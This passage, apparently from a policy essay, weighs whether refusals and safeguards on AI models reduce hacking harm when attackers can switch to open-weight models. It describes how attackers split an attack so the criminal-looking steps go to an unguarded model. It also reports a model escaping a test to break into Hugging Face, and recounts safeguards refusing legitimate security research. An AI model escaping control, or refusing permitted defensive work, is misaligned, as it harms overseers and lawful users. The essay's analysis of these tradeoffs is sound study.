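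Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, because software makers often publish the fix in their code before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn such fixes into attacks on Firefox, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox releases updates every week, so an attacker could have several days to use the attack. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers caution that a better open-weight model might succeed. Shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it would protect users whichever model an attacker had.

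Developers of open-weight models can delay too. Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing open models in stages, after asking whether the model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it. This is a sensible use of delay, but the developer has to judge readiness correctly the first time, because it can't take the weights back if defenders turn out to need another three months.

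### Four models and one gap

Suppose four companies offer equally good models, attackers can switch between them freely, and the attack can't be carried out any other way. If one company adds a perfect safeguard, attackers use the other three models and the safeguard averts no harm. Adding perfect safeguards at the second and third companies also averts no harm, but adding one at the fourth averts all of it.

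The first three safeguards made no difference when they were introduced, but the fourth company doesn't deserve all the credit. Once all four models have safeguards, any of the companies could undo the whole benefit by dropping its own. What one company's safeguard prevents therefore depends on what the others do.

The difficulty of switching models makes this less extreme. Suppose attackers don't know which models have safeguards, so they try models in random order, and some give up after each refusal.

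| Models with safeguards | Harm averted if nobody gives up | If 20% give up after each refusal | If 50% give up after each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If half the attackers give up after each refusal, safeguards at three of the four companies can avert more than half the harm. But if attackers know which model has no safeguard, they will start with that one, and the other companies' safeguards will avert none of the harm. ReliaQuest found forum threads that rank uncensored models, which help attackers choose such a model first.

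The three safeguards also prevent some harm if the unguarded model is less useful to attackers. If an attack using it does 60 percent as much harm, the safeguards avert 40 percent of the harm even when switching takes no effort and every attacker knows which model is unguarded.

In practice, the fourth model is often an open-weight one. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users. To prevent that increase, the developer would have had to keep the weights private or leave the dangerous abilities out of the model, and every other developer that reached the same level would have had to do the same.

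### Novices, criminal groups and states

The people in the example would not all respond the same way. The table below shows how the conditions that govern displacement apply to three kinds of attacker. The entries are judgments based on the available cases.

| Condition | Novices | Organized criminals | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Can be high, since many can't set up another model | Moderate, since they can buy accounts or rent computers | Very low |
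| Closeness of the substitute | Poor if the user can't spot the model's mistakes | Good for routine attacks | Good, and they also have skilled staff |
| Commitment | Often casual | Strong while the crime pays | Strong |
| Visibility of the safeguard | They discover it when the model refuses | They compare models and share results | They can test models in advance |
| Likely value of dr | Lowest | High for routine attacks | Close to 1 |

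A novice most resembles the fugitive who wanted a ride to Cuba, but the novice's options are improving. OALABS found that the hacker in Addis Ababa typed vague requests and the AI did most of the technical work. Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer. If so, a firm refusal would have delayed him by little more than the time it takes to install Qwen. But Uren's claim is untested, and the novices in the chat logs that Cisco analyzed often couldn't repair what their models had built.

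The hijacking analogy works best for organized criminals, who, like the PFLP, have resources and alternatives. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, has repeatedly closed services that criminals use to spread malicious software. Uren reports that Bumblebee, closed in May 2024, was back by October, and that SystemBC returned within three months. Customers of other closed services moved to Rhadamanthys until police took it down in November 2025. However, the security company Proofpoint noted that criminals had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around new tools, and that some sellers became more suspicious of buyers.

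A refusal hinders states the least. Saxe (2026) claims in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants with traditional methods. If that is even roughly true, r is close to 1 for a state that goes back to those methods to attack a single target. AI could still let the same team attack many more targets at once, and a refusal might limit that until the team set up another model.

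### Where the hijacking analogy fails

Each hijacker needed his own weapon, and a guard who confiscated a pistol took it out of use. But once one person has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and posted the result, thousands of others can download it. If removing the safeguards takes an expert 100 hours and 1,000 people use the copy, the work averages six minutes per user.

The substitute AI models also improve every few months. In 1972, an airline without metal detectors was no more useful to a hijacker in June than in January, and although terrorists learned from one another's methods, this took years. Even a careful measurement of displacement between AI models in the spring of 2026 would have been outdated by the autumn, because GLM-5.3 came out in August.

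Unlike a hijacker, who could board only one plane, an attacker can use several AI models at once. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A closed model without safeguards would complete each step 95 percent of the time, and an open-weight model 85 percent. The attacker would succeed 60 percent of the time with the closed model alone and 20 percent with the open one alone, so r is one third. But if the closed model refuses only the two steps that look criminal, the attacker can use the open model for those and the closed model for the other eight, which raises the chance of success to 48 percent and r to 0.8. Tests that compare one model with another don't measure the effect of combining them, and a company that sees only the eight innocent-looking steps would not notice the attack.

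Defenders can act faster with closed models than they could at airports, which took months to install new equipment. A company can change the filter on a closed model for all its users in a day. Researchers have found many jailbreaks even in leading closed models, but The Next Web similarly points out that the developer of a closed model can fix it after someone finds a way around its safeguards.

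### Lawful users switch too

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's security staff tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's account, which Willison quotes, this required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to their own copy of GLM-5.2 and completed the analysis.

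Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* points out that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. It also warns that most organizations couldn't have switched as quickly, because running open-weight models isn't their business. One incident at an unusually capable company is weak evidence for the claim by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

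Less dramatic cases are probably more common. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in its own software. Both models refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that, because of such refusals, security vendors are building products that use several models, including open-weight ones the vendors host themselves.

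Several researchers in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) are frustrated by restrictions on AI models. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says that asking an AI to exploit a bug can be an essential step in checking that the bug is real and worth fixing. An attacker could make the same request. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains that restrictions change almost daily, even for users the AI companies have vetted, and that this pushes serious researchers toward models such as GLM.

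But some of these people would use local models anyway. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense told Begeek that his team keeps vulnerability research off cloud services so that sensitive flaws don't leak. Attributing every researcher's preference for open-weight models to safeguards would therefore exaggerate the downside of safeguards.

We can add this loss to the estimate. Suppose defenders use the closed model for work that would avert 100 units of harm, and the safeguard blocks a fifth of it. If they switch to an open-weight model that is 0.6 times as good, they lose 8 units and the safeguard's net benefit falls from 54 to 46. If the open-weight model is 0.95 times as good, they lose only 1 unit, and the net benefit is 35.5. A better substitute therefore reduces both the benefit of a safeguard and the loss to lawful users. The estimate leaves out the time defenders lose while switching, which can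 be the most serious loss during an attack.

### When attackers move out of sight

When attackers move to an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody can study their requests, link their accounts, or warn victims or the police. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers private use without guardrails a greater danger than the restricted closed model. His examples include attackers who find unknown flaws without anyone noticing, and fraudsters who automate long investment scams.

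Refusing requests can therefore prevent less harm than allowing some of them and monitoring how they are used. Suppose the company refuses none of the 100 attackers but monitors them all, and stops 45 before they do harm. That averts 45 units of harm, compared with 54 from refusals in the original example and 36.5 from refusals when the open-weight model is almost as good. In his other essay, Saxe recommends a similar approach of making the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

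Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. If so, monitoring would catch few people and his own proposal would achieve less. But the chat logs and the 2026 forum posts suggest that many hackers do rely on closed models, so his proposal could achieve more than his argument implies.

Monitoring also has limits. The company would be knowingly helping some criminals while it gathered evidence, and it would have to recognize them among many more legitimate users. In the OALABS case, the companies' automated checks flagged at most about one session in a hundred, and the hacker carried on. If monitoring stopped only 10 of the 100 attackers, refusals would be better in both versions of the example.

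### Are restrictions on the best models moot?

Uren calls restrictions "moot" because free models can already do ordinary hacking and safeguards on closed models don't stop someone who claims to have permission. He expects that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos on their desk, and concludes that governments should work on fixing weak systems because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle."

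The two parts support different conclusions. The hacker in Addis Ababa got around the safeguards without switching models, so his case is a reason to improve them or monitor users more closely. It doesn't show that better safeguards would be useless. The claim about free models concerns displacement and is strongest for ordinary hacking. But the restrictions debated in June applied to much more capable models, which no open-weight model had yet matched.

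Uren also judges the police by a more generous standard. In the same newsletter, he defends Operation Endgame even though many of the services it shuts down return, because criminals lose time and effort with each closure. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. A safeguard that forces attackers to change tools every few months could be worthwhile for the same reason.

By early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had instead concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos that spring. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a new level of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had treated hacking as a harder case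 than earlier fears about open models.

This argument is about how much harm the attacks would do, rather than how many attackers would switch. If the harm is small, a safeguard can't prevent much even if nobody switches. But GLM-5.3 is a weak test of what would have happened in April. By the time its weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months and had fixed at least some of the flaws it found. A month is also a short time to detect attacks, since victims may not know someone has broken in.

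A rush of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, an essay dated October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability in measured terms. He still thought some warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminals' hands.

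The evidence from October is inconclusive. A disclosed vulnerability isn't an attack, and we would expect disclosures to surge if defenders were using AI well. Lambert notes that even an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website. But Britain's cybersecurity agency reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, which weakens Lambert's earlier claim that little had changed.

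ReliaQuest replies to arguments like Uren's that safeguards are still useful if they push attackers onto worse tools. This is correct whenever r is below 1, but the benefit can be very small. In the original example, the 50 people who switch to the open-weight model do 20 units less harm than they would have with the closed one. If r is 0.95, they do only 2.5 units less. The other 34 units averted come from the 20 people who quit and the 20 who turn to methods without AI. Restrictions would be moot only if hardly anyone were in those two groups.
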